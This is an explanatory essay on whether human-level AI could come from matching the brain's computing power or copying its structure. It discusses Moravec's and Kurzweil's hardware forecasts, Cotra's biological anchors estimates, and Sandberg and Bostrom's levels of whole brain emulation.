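# Can AI reach human-level thinking by matching the brain's computing power and structure?

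## What it would mean to match a human brain

Human-level AI is AI that performs the range of cognitive tasks people perform, at least as well as they do. The human brain is the only system known to cover that whole range, so people have long looked to it for clues about when such AI will arrive or how to build it. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists estimates of the brain's capacity that go back to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1958.

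Some people expect human-level AI once computers match the brain's processing power. Others think somebody will have to map or copy the brain's wiring first. Still others think we can learn very little from comparisons with the brain about how such AI will work or when it will arrive. They disagree partly because "match" can mean different things, since a machine could match a brain's speed without matching its wiring or behaviour.

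### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. It has a cell body, branches called dendrites that mostly receive signals, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The main signal is the spike, a brief electrical pulse. At rest, the voltage across a neuron's outer membrane is typically about −70 millivolts. Incoming signals push it up or down, and if it climbs to roughly −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in and the voltage spikes. The spike travels down the axon to its many endings, most of which meet another neuron at a junction called a synapse. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a thin gap and shift the receiving neuron's voltage, making that neuron more or less likely to fire its own spike.

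Modellers often summarize the size of this shift as a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with past activity on both sides of the synapse, and those changes are a large part of how brains learn.

A human brain is usually said to have about 10^11 neurons (100 billion) and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron. The more exact figure of 86 billion neurons, which appears in thousands of papers, comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that a sample of four only places the male average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion, at 95% confidence. The one other count he could find used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and implies an average between 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. The uncertainty about neurons hardly matters for arguments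 that deal in powers of ten, but the tenfold uncertainty about synapses does.

Most neurons also fire infrequently. Some can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes use energy, and Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimates an average of 0.1 to 1 per second. Multiplying that rate by the number of synapses gives about 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. Many attempts to express the brain's processing power in a computer's terms start from this figure.

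This account leaves out the chemicals that neurons release into the surrounding tissue, which alter the activity of whole groups of cells, and the electrical junctions that directly connect some neurons. It also leaves out the brain's non-neuronal cells, which are about as numerous as its neurons and some of which seem to take part in signalling. Experts disagree about how much of this a model needs. Carlsmith interviewed them and had the impression that their views depend a lot on where they start. Some take a simple model as the default and ask for evidence that it needs more, while others begin with the full biological complexity and ask for evidence that anything can be left out.

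### Amounts of computing and rates of computing

A FLOP (floating point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers. The number of FLOP measures a total amount of computing, much as kilometres measure distance. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures processing power, much as kilometres per hour measure speed. The two terms are easy to confuse in writing, and forecasts of human-level AI use both.

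They need both because making an AI system and using it each require computation. Running compute is the processing power needed to operate a finished system. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce the system by learning from data. It is usually enormous because training means running the system again and again. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, played about 4.9 million games against itself. Carlsmith's other example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A V100, a chip that cost around $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s. At full speed, it could label the picture in a ten-thousandth of a second, but the training would take 28 hours.

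According to *trading off compute in training and inference*, from the research group Epoch AI, a single use of a language model takes, as a rule of thumb, roughly the square root of the compute used to train it, although all the uses over a model's lifetime often add up to more compute than the training. Extra running compute can improve a model's answers, but it does not fully make up for a smaller training run. In the data behind *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, models with more training compute scored higher at every level of running compute.

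A computer that could run a human-level system may be far too small to train one. In a person, the counterpart of running compute is the brain's processing power, but the counterpart of training compute is much less obvious. It might be the computing a brain does while it grows up, or all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used quantities like these as "biological anchors", meaning guesses from biology at the compute needed to train advanced AI. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* describes six of them. The compute needed for a given result also falls over time as researchers find more efficient methods. Forecasters often multiply physical computing by the gains from this algorithmic progress to get what they call effective compute.

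FLOP/s also doesn't measure memory or how fast a machine can move data. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a very large brain simulation, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. When Carlsmith calls some number of FLOP/s "enough", he assumes that memory and communication are adequate. That is reasonable for isolating one quantity, but it means we can't tell from his figures which actual computers would be sufficient.

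### Copying what a brain does and copying how it does it

A computer can equal the brain's processing power without resembling it in any other way. Matching the brain's structure means reproducing how its parts connect, and a map of which neurons connect to which is called a connectome. Even among animals, one brain can have more neurons than another but organise them differently. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, about three times the human number. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The rest of the elephant's brain had about 6 billion, while the human cerebral cortex alone has around 16 billion.

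People who want to copy a brain distinguish further between a simulation and an emulation. The distinction comes from computer science, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, applied it to brains. A simulation reproduces the outward results, whereas an emulation also reproduces the internal process that leads to them. Sandberg and Bostrom give a strict version. Take a system with an internal state x, which receives inputs I and produces outputs O:

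x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

Here f is the rule that updates the system's state from one moment to the next, and g is the rule that turns that state into output. A different system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the original if, starting in nearly the same state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This condition excludes a machine whose outputs match only because G was chosen to make them match.

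Even a near-perfect copy of a brain would probably fail the strict test. Three neurons are enough to produce chaotic behaviour, in which tiny initial differences grow until two nearly identical systems behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the copy's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The copy would then behave in a way the original could have.

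*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there wasn't one. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

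A whole brain emulation is a program that reproduces a particular brain's internal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. Choosing that level is a large part of the problem. Software that emulates an old computer copies the contents of its memory and the way its processor changes them, but ignores the electronics underneath. Nobody has established where the equivalent cut-off lies in a brain. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* proposes a minimum: nearly all the neurons, a connectome accurate down to individual synapses, a variety of cell types, and a time resolution fine enough to follow spikes. It allows each neuron to be a single point with no internal shape. A model that meets these conditions counts as an emulation but may still be inaccurate.

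This route is attractive because it might work without a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that the builders need a complete description of the brain's parts and of the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. They would not need to know why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is.

Human-level AI, by contrast, only has to do the tasks as well as people do, and it does not have to reproduce any particular person's outputs. For example, a program can play excellent Go without making the moves that any given player would make.

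### Enough, necessary, and when

Someone who says that AI will reach human level when computers match the brain could be making any of these claims, or all of them:

- Brain-scale computing is enough for human-level AI.
- Brain-scale computing is necessary for human-level AI.
- The date at which computers reach brain scale tells us the date of human-level AI.

The brain is decent evidence that matching its computing power would be enough, in principle, for human-level thinking. If ordinary computers can do what the brain does at all, some number of FLOP/s will be enough. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, but he warns that the software may be very hard to create. Saying that this much computing power is enough in practice is a much stronger claim, since it requires people to find that software.

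The brain is poor evidence that matching it is necessary for human-level thinking. Showing that would require ruling out every more efficient method, including methods nobody has thought of. Evolution also worked under restrictions that engineers don't share, such as having to grow the brain from a cell and being unable to redesign it from scratch. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes a great many neural spikes, while a computer does it with one FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the idea that an AI as smart as a human might need about as much computing power as a brain one of several "intuitively compelling guesses", which seems about the right description.

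A hardware trend can predict the year human-level AI will arrive only if brain-scale computing is both necessary and enough in practice. The first condition means human-level AI cannot arrive before the hardware does, and the second means it should arrive soon after. Showing that brain-scale computing is enough in principle establishes neither condition. Carlsmith notes that superintelligent aliens might be able to build the system on the computers we already have, which tells us very little about when humans will manage it. When he wrote in 2020, existing machines already covered the range he found most plausible, from the V100 at the lower end to the Fugaku supercomputer, with about 4×10^17 FLOP/s, at the upper end, but he did not conclude that human-level AI was close. The best-known forecasters from hardware, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, also accepted that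 software was a separate problem and offered separate arguments about it.

### The old bridge

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain what we can and cannot learn from the brain about computing requirements. You want to build a bridge across the local river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists, so you go and look at it. If it is made of 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 is enough. You don't know the minimum, because the builders may have used far more than they needed.

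There may be exceptions. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the study, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, the brain's capacity would be a fair guide to the minimum computing power those tasks require. Carlsmith did not investigate whether this is true.

Now suppose the old bridge is made of steel. You could still try to work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, but there is no answer to how many bricks are "equivalent" to the bridge until you say what you want to know. The same is true of brains, because they are not digital computers and have no FLOP/s rating.

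People who talk about the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain may mean the fewest operations per second that could do the brain's tasks by any method, and that minimum is unknown. Or they may mean the fewest that could do the tasks the way the brain does them, in which case the number depends on how closely the method must resemble the brain's. Carlsmith compares this with asking how many FLOP/s it takes to play the video game Donkey Kong the way an old 6502 microprocessor plays it. The answer changes with whether the copy must include every transistor, only the logic gates, or only the larger units. Similarly, simulating every transistor in a V100 would take many more FLOP/s than the 10^14 that the chip itself performs.

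A third meaning is the processing power of the first human-level system that people will actually build. This figure matters most for predicting when that will happen, but it depends on training methods and data as well as on anything we could learn from the brain.

### Why new ideas come into it

Generative AI systems learn from large collections of text, images or code and produce more of the same kinds of material. Their artificial neurons were partly inspired by real ones, but their wiring is not copied from any connectome, so they can be used to test whether thinking requires a brain's structure. A natural test is whether they can have ideas that are new to everyone, not only to the system, because a system that learns from what people have already produced might only be able to rearrange it. If they can, this part of thinking does not require copying the brain. If they cannot, they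 could be missing some feature of the brain's structure, but they could also need more computing power, different training or a way to try ideas out in the world.

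## The case that enough computing power leads to human-level AI

People who expect cheap computing to bring human-level AI usually reason like this:

1. The brain is a physical system, and it thinks.
2. A computer can calculate whatever the brain does that matters for thinking.
3. So a computer with enough processing power and memory, running the right program, could think as well as a person.
4. Once that much computing is cheap, researchers will find the program.

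The claim that a suitable computer could think is often called the existence argument, because brains exist and so engineers aren't attempting something impossible. The argument doesn't show when a computer will think, because any date depends on the separate claim that researchers will find the right program. Most of the disagreement is about that second claim.

### Is thinking a kind of computation?

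Someone who believes in an immaterial soul can deny that the brain does the thinking. The usual reply is that physical changes to the brain greatly alter thought. Anaesthetics stop it, and a stroke in one small area can take away a person's speech while sparing many other abilities. This doesn't disprove the soul, but it leaves the soul no obvious role in solving equations or planning a journey. The argument for human-level AI also doesn't need a theory of consciousness, since you can accept that a machine could do everything a person does while doubting that it would feel anything.

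Tracking voltage differences smaller than the brain's own noise would not improve a model of the brain. This answers another objection, that voltages in the brain vary continuously whereas a computer stores numbers to a limited precision.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose made a more radical objection in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), arguing that some human thought isn't computation at all. His argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any set of formal rules for proving statements that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement that is true but that the rules cannot prove, provided the rules are consistent. Penrose holds that a mathematician can see that the statement is true. If the mathematician's own reasoning were just a set of formal rules, Gödel's construction would produce a truth that the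 mathematician could not establish. Penrose concludes that no set of formal rules, and therefore no computer program, captures mathematical understanding.

The standard reply is that Gödel's result shows only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and a computer can prove this too. To assert the statement without that condition, a person has to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about whatever rules describe their own reasoning. People make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs, so those rules might be inconsistent.

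Penrose also needs the brain to contain a physical process that no computer could calculate, and known physics doesn't seem to include one. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the process arises from quantum effects in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape. Their proposal depends on a theory of gravity that nobody has yet worked out. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the necessary quantum states would break down in a warm brain within about 10^-13 seconds, while neurons take milliseconds to act. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions. Still, the proposal requires both an argument from logic that looks flawed and unknown physics, so it is a weak reason to reject the existence argument.

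A more practical worry is that human-level AI might require an impractically large amount of computing power. Simulating every molecule in a brain, for example, would take far more than anyone expects to have. Turning the existence argument into a forecast requires an estimate of how much computing power is enough.

### Moravec's calculation

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He had worked on robot vision for years, and the retina performs a task that robot vision programs also perform, so he could compare the two directly without deciding what happens inside a neuron.

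About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports whether there is an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it does so about ten times a second. A vision program needs roughly 100 computer instructions to make one such detection. To match the retina, a computer therefore needs

10^6 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by that number and got 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). An instruction isn't exactly a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. Carlsmith's later figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is ten times as high.

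Moravec's total allows only about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he accepted was probably too few to simulate one. He instead assumed efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue matched a computer running at about 3 million MIPS at chess, or one thirtieth of his figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a loose check, because nobody had measured that fraction and a three-hundredth would also have seemed plausible.

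The same journal published *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange between Moravec and his readers. Anders Sandberg objected that the retina may not represent the rest of the brain, because it is flat, highly optimised and very regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also preferred to scale up by the number of neurons rather than volume, and the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too low, but a smaller multiplier makes it too high. His own rough count of signals between groups of cortical neurons gave 10^16 per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec defended using volume by arguing that evolution can build two small neurons or one large one with the same resources, so it should maximise computing per unit of tissue rather than per cell.

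In the same exchange, Paul Hughes suggested that if microtubules take part in the brain's computing, Moravec would have to raise his estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had measured what the whole retina accomplishes, by whatever mechanism. That reply holds for the retina, but his estimate for the whole brain still assumes that other brain tissue does about as much computing per cubic centimetre.

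### Reading a date off the trend

Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to have more than enough power within about a decade, but he didn't think anybody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what a person could do. He therefore focused on when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000.

Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. An individual AI program in 1998 could use around 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take between 17 and 18 more doublings, which means about 2016 if each takes a year and about 2024 if each takes 18 months. Moravec expected computers to reach that level in the 2020s, and home computers to have it before 2030. He thought machines would take longer to match people's abilities, but that at the current pace they would overtake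 people even at movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction by about 2050.

Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the number of connections between neurons. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2×10^16 calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that level around 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used an estimate of 10^16 and predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone.

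Kurzweil's 1999 estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's, but their hardware dates are close because even a large difference in computing power takes only a few years to cover when growth is exponential. If computing power doubles every year, it grows 200-fold in less than eight years. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the brain and still get roughly the right year for the hardware, provided the trend continues.

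### Who writes the program?

Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain, as better scanning let researchers learn its methods region by region. Moravec argued that a lack of computing power had slowed the search for that software. By his account, computers in general became about a hundred thousand times as powerful from 1960 to 1990, but AI groups could afford only small machines, and a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. The power available to AI programs then doubled yearly, and stalled fields began to progress. For example, programs for reading printed text had relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, but once computers passed 100 MIPS, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

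Hanson replied that Moravec had chosen his evidence from the wrong fields. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they expected computing power to be the limit there. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by a program's knowledge of the world, and faster chess machines are weak evidence about those problems. Moravec answered that the pioneers had made "a giant mistake" by trying to copy only conscious reasoning, when most human intuition is unconscious and needs huge amounts of computing and knowledge. Hanson then asked whether cheap hardware would speed up the collection of that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks could appear in extreme cases, but thought that computing power was what limited progress at the time.

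In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec allowed that missing concepts might be holding back artificial reasoning, but he called that explanation "preposterous" for sensing. Eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second, he argued, and no program can make sense of that much without a powerful machine. His case is strongest for sensing, as Hanson said it would be.

Hanson also asked why not fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest, if computing power determines the pace of progress. Moravec answered with a made-up example. Suppose a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. On the same budget, ten researchers with supercomputers would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, since "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This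 is a large concession, because if the program takes many attempts to find, the hardware determines only the earliest possible date. The actual date also depends on how many people are searching and how hard the search is.

In the same exchange, Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, cited the "fifth generation" AI project, which achieved little although its promoters had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform. He argued that AI needs the proper structure as well as speed. Moravec thought this underrated scale. Nobody expects a mouse, whose brain is about a thousandth the size of a person's, to think like a person, and he estimated that AI programs had fallen short of human brainpower by a much larger factor, a hundred million.

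He expected the search to succeed mainly because evolution had already succeeded once. He estimated that natural selection produced human intelligence in at most about 10^18 survival experiments, including failures, through small steps that each helped the animal. Engineers could also take small steps, funded by sales of useful robots, and look at the biological solutions when they got stuck.

### From running compute to training compute

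Machine learning gives the argument a better answer to the problem of how to get the software. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. If that works for human-level abilities, computing power can do much of the search for the right program as well as run it.

But then the brain's processing power is the wrong number to compare with a hardware trend. Moravec partly recognized this in 1998, when he imagined factories training robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots. He still based his forecast dates on the computing power needed to run a robot's mind rather than to train it.

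In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) forecast when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive by asking how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody would be able to afford it. She defined TAI as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for instance by making the economy grow ten times as fast. This isn't the same as human-level AI, although she expected that a single system with that much impact would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do.

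This assumes that computing power is the bottleneck. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's work, Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, acknowledges that developers also need researchers, experiments and, above all, some way to give a system an enormous number of tries at the tasks that matter. Arranging millions of attempts at original scientific research may be too difficult. Others object that no amount of training will produce real understanding without a fundamentally new approach. Karnofsky doubts that understanding differs deeply from very good pattern recognition. He also replies that needing some breakthroughs doesn't invalidate the forecast, since researchers have decades to make them and plenty of money to try. I think that reply is fair, but it supports "probably this century" much better than any particular year.

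### The six anchors

Cotra used six definitions of what counts as "training" a brain. Most of them rely on a horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. She measured it in subjective time, the time a person would take to get through the same material. The horizon may be about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but it could be years for running a company.

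| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing one brain does from birth to about age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's processing power, with a horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with a horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
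| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with a horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power and the amount of information in human DNA, with a horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | The computing done by all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training would take more computing than any of the anchors implies. The weights are Cotra's judgements, and she said others could reasonably choose different ones.

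The lifetime anchor is the easiest to work out. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, does

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

That was only about ten times the computing DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra thought it far too low, because AI systems learn much less efficiently than people. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading, and AlphaStar had 400,000 years' worth of play. Evolution may also have built a good deal into babies, such as a grasp of faces or of how objects move. Cotra therefore raised the median a thousandfold, to 10^27, and called the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary. She raised it again, to 10^28, because companies could already afford the lower amounts and would presumably have trained a transformative system if so little computing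 were enough.

For the neural-network anchors, she began with the processing power of the finished system. She took 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, in case human designs are less efficient. A network of that size would have about 3×10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which is close to the number of synapses in a brain. Bigger networks need more examples, and her rule for how many was 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters. Training compute is then

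running compute × horizon length × number of examples.

With 3×10^14 parameters, the rule gives about 6.5×10^14 examples. The middle of the long-horizon range is about a year, or 3.2×10^7 seconds, so the total is

10^16 × 3.2×10^7 × 6.5×10^14 ≈ 2×10^38 FLOP.

Cotra's median, 10^38, differs slightly from this total because she combined ranges of values rather than single middle ones. The total falls about a thousandfold if the horizon is nine hours instead of a year, and another thousandfold if it is half a minute.

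The horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought it might be long because evolution probably selected people for how quickly they learn over whole lifetimes, so developers might need equally long trials to train the same ability. But developers may be able to avoid such long trials by giving feedback on each step of a task, and a system that has learned to write a good next sentence might write a whole essay by doing it repeatedly. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota, for example, learned to win games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of two minutes.

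The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5×10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome, because evolution selected compact genomes that grow into large brains rather than selecting the brains directly. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything similar. She calculated that if they could, training a system to learn new video games as fast as a person does would cost only a few million dollars, yet nobody had done it.

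For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10^4 FLOP/s. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time, over 10^16 seconds, this gives

10^4 × 10^21 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra's estimate of the computing done by our animal ancestors over the course of evolution leaves out whatever it would take to simulate their surroundings. On the other hand, evolution was wasteful. AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft at a professional level, and its entire training used less computing than the ancestors in Cotra's estimate did in one second. Cotra thought it about 90% likely that the evolutionary total or less would be enough for human-level AI.

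### From computing to dates

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so training at the medium-horizon median would have cost 3×10^17 dollars, far more than all the money in the world. Cotra expected three trends to make it affordable. As Epoch AI describes them, better methods would halve the computing needed every two to three years, the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the biggest national economy. She also limited how far methods and prices could improve.

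If better methods halve the computation needed for training every two and a half years, and the price of computation halves at the same rate, each falls about a thousandfold by 2045, and the training run would cost roughly $300 billion. If the American economy grows 3% a year, 1% of it would by then be a little over $400 billion. On the medium-horizon anchor, somebody could therefore afford the training run in the mid-2040s.

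Cotra did this with a probability distribution for each anchor. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She assumed that AI would not arrive this century if it needed more computing power than the evolution anchor, which is partly why the last figure isn't higher.

Astral Codex Ten also changed Cotra's assumptions. It gave more weight to the lifetime anchor and none to the genome anchor, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of the economy, and slowed both economic growth and the fall in computing prices, but it assumed that methods would improve faster. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. It moved so little because the forecast relies on exponential trends, as Moravec's and Kurzweil's did, and it could change much more if those trends are wrong. Astral Codex Ten later reported that Cotra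 had underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI sooner than she did, rejected the whole method.

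## The case that the brain's structure has to be copied

Moravec trusted researchers to find the program for human-level AI, and Cotra trusted training to find it. Other people doubt that either search will succeed, or expect it to cost far more than it should, unless the searchers take more from the one system that already works. They make two claims of very different strength:

- Human-level thinking needs the wiring of a real brain, so somebody has to map a brain and copy it.
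- AI needs certain features that brains have and today's systems lack, such as the ability to go on learning throughout life.

You can accept the second claim without taking any interest in connectomes.

One problem with the first claim is that no two people have the same wiring, yet nearly everyone can hold a conversation or plan a journey. Another is that the human genome holds only about 6×10^9 bits, too few to list the connections in a brain with at least 10^14 synapses, so genes can only encode rules for growing a brain. A defender could make the weaker claim that thinking needs the general kind of wiring these rules produce, and that copying an existing brain is the only realistic way to get it.

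*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop for neuroscientists and AI researchers, includes a statement by the engineer Ali Minai that comes close to arguing that the brain's structure has to be copied. He says that complex systems need very specific architectures to work, and that these are rare and hard to find. Evolution found one, so copying it might be easier than searching for another, but Minai doesn't draw that conclusion. He wants engineers to study biology for design ideas, and he accepts that learning from data works, though it takes a lot of data and computing. Even if working architectures are rare, the brain's may not be the only one.

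### Copying the parts without understanding the whole

Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that whole brain emulation would avoid the need to design a mind. The builders would have to know how the brain's parts behave, but not why they are organised as they are. Suppose the brain combines an object's colour and shape into one perception by making groups of neurons oscillate together. Builders who had never heard of these oscillations would still reproduce them if their model of the neurons and connections was correct.

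Sandberg and Bostrom think the builders would still need to know enough to decide which data to collect, and enough about higher-level behaviour to test whether the copy worked.

The plan also depends on scale separation, meaning that a system's large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the fine details of its small-scale behaviour. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser will grow and decay without following every atom. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so predicting them means simulating the small scales too. Nobody has shown that brains have it, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed. They hope that scale separation exists at some level between atoms and whole brain regions. If it doesn't, they say, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

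They presented emulation as one possible route to machine intelligence. If researchers came to understand the brain's higher-level workings first, they could probably use that knowledge to build AI directly, which would remove some of the reasons for emulating a brain. Partial success at emulation might also help AI, for example if someone simulated a small cortical circuit and its learning rules efficiently enough to use it as a general learning system. Emulation appealed to them partly because it has a well-defined goal, whereas in 2008 they saw no clear way to measure how far AI was from success.

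Their criteria for success distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which would have the full range of human behaviour and learning ability, from an "individual" one, which would also keep most of one person's memories and skills. Human-level AI needs only the first, so a copy with none of the person's memories could still be enough.

### How much detail to copy

Sandberg and Bostrom's report grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where the neuroscientist John Fiala proposed a scale of detail that they adapted into eleven levels. For most levels, they estimated the processing power needed and gave a range for the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it. The earlier date in each range is based on extrapolating the price of supercomputers, and the later one on extrapolating the price of ordinary computers.

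| Level | What the model represents | FLOP/s | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large functional modules, as in classic AI | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3 | The average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons' spikes and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in small compartments of each neuron | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
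| 6 | The same, plus concentrations of signalling and other small molecules | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
| 7 | The same, plus proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 2048–2093 |
| 8 | The same, plus the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052–2100 |
| 9 | The same, plus where those complexes are in the cell | 10^30 | 2063–2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | No estimate | No estimate |

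The level 4 figure seems to contain a slip. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP for each update and 1,000 updates a second, which gives

10^15 × 10 × 10^3 = 10^19 FLOP/s,

or ten times the number they print. By their own reckoning a tenfold error moves the date by only about five years.

Emulating the brain at the top level of the table needs little computing, but the builders would have to know what each region of the brain computes, and anybody who knew that would be close to knowing how to build AI without copying a brain. At the bottom level, the rules come from physics, but the emulation would need an absurd amount of computing. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop expected an emulation to need a level of detail between levels 4 and 6. Level 6 needs about ten million times as much computing as level 4. Two participants were more optimistic, and two thought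 the first emulations might need details from levels 8 or 9.

Carlsmith estimates that matching the brain's abilities takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as the figure for level 3. Copying the brain takes more computing power than matching its abilities because people who don't know what a part is for can't safely leave it out. An emulation at level 5 would need ten million times Carlsmith's figure. Sandberg and Bostrom still thought one might run before the middle of the century if that level turned out to be enough.

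Researchers would also have to scan the brain at a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres and turn the images into a working model. Electron microscopes can show individual synapses but reveal little about their chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that the order in which scanning, image interpretation and computing power mature would affect how much warning people got. If computing power came last, emulations of larger and larger animals would probably appear before human ones. If scanning or interpretation came last, computers would already be powerful enough, and the step from emulating simple animals to emulating people could be quick.

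All of this supports the view that copying a brain could produce human-level AI, but it gives no reason to think that other methods would fail.

### What NeuroAI researchers think is missing

The weaker claim has organised support in NeuroAI, a field that applies neuroscience to AI and AI to neuroscience. Fellous and colleagues point out that language models learn only during training, because using them afterwards doesn't change their connection weights. Animals adapt over seconds when they get used to a noise, over hours when they adjust a movement, and over years as they gain experience.

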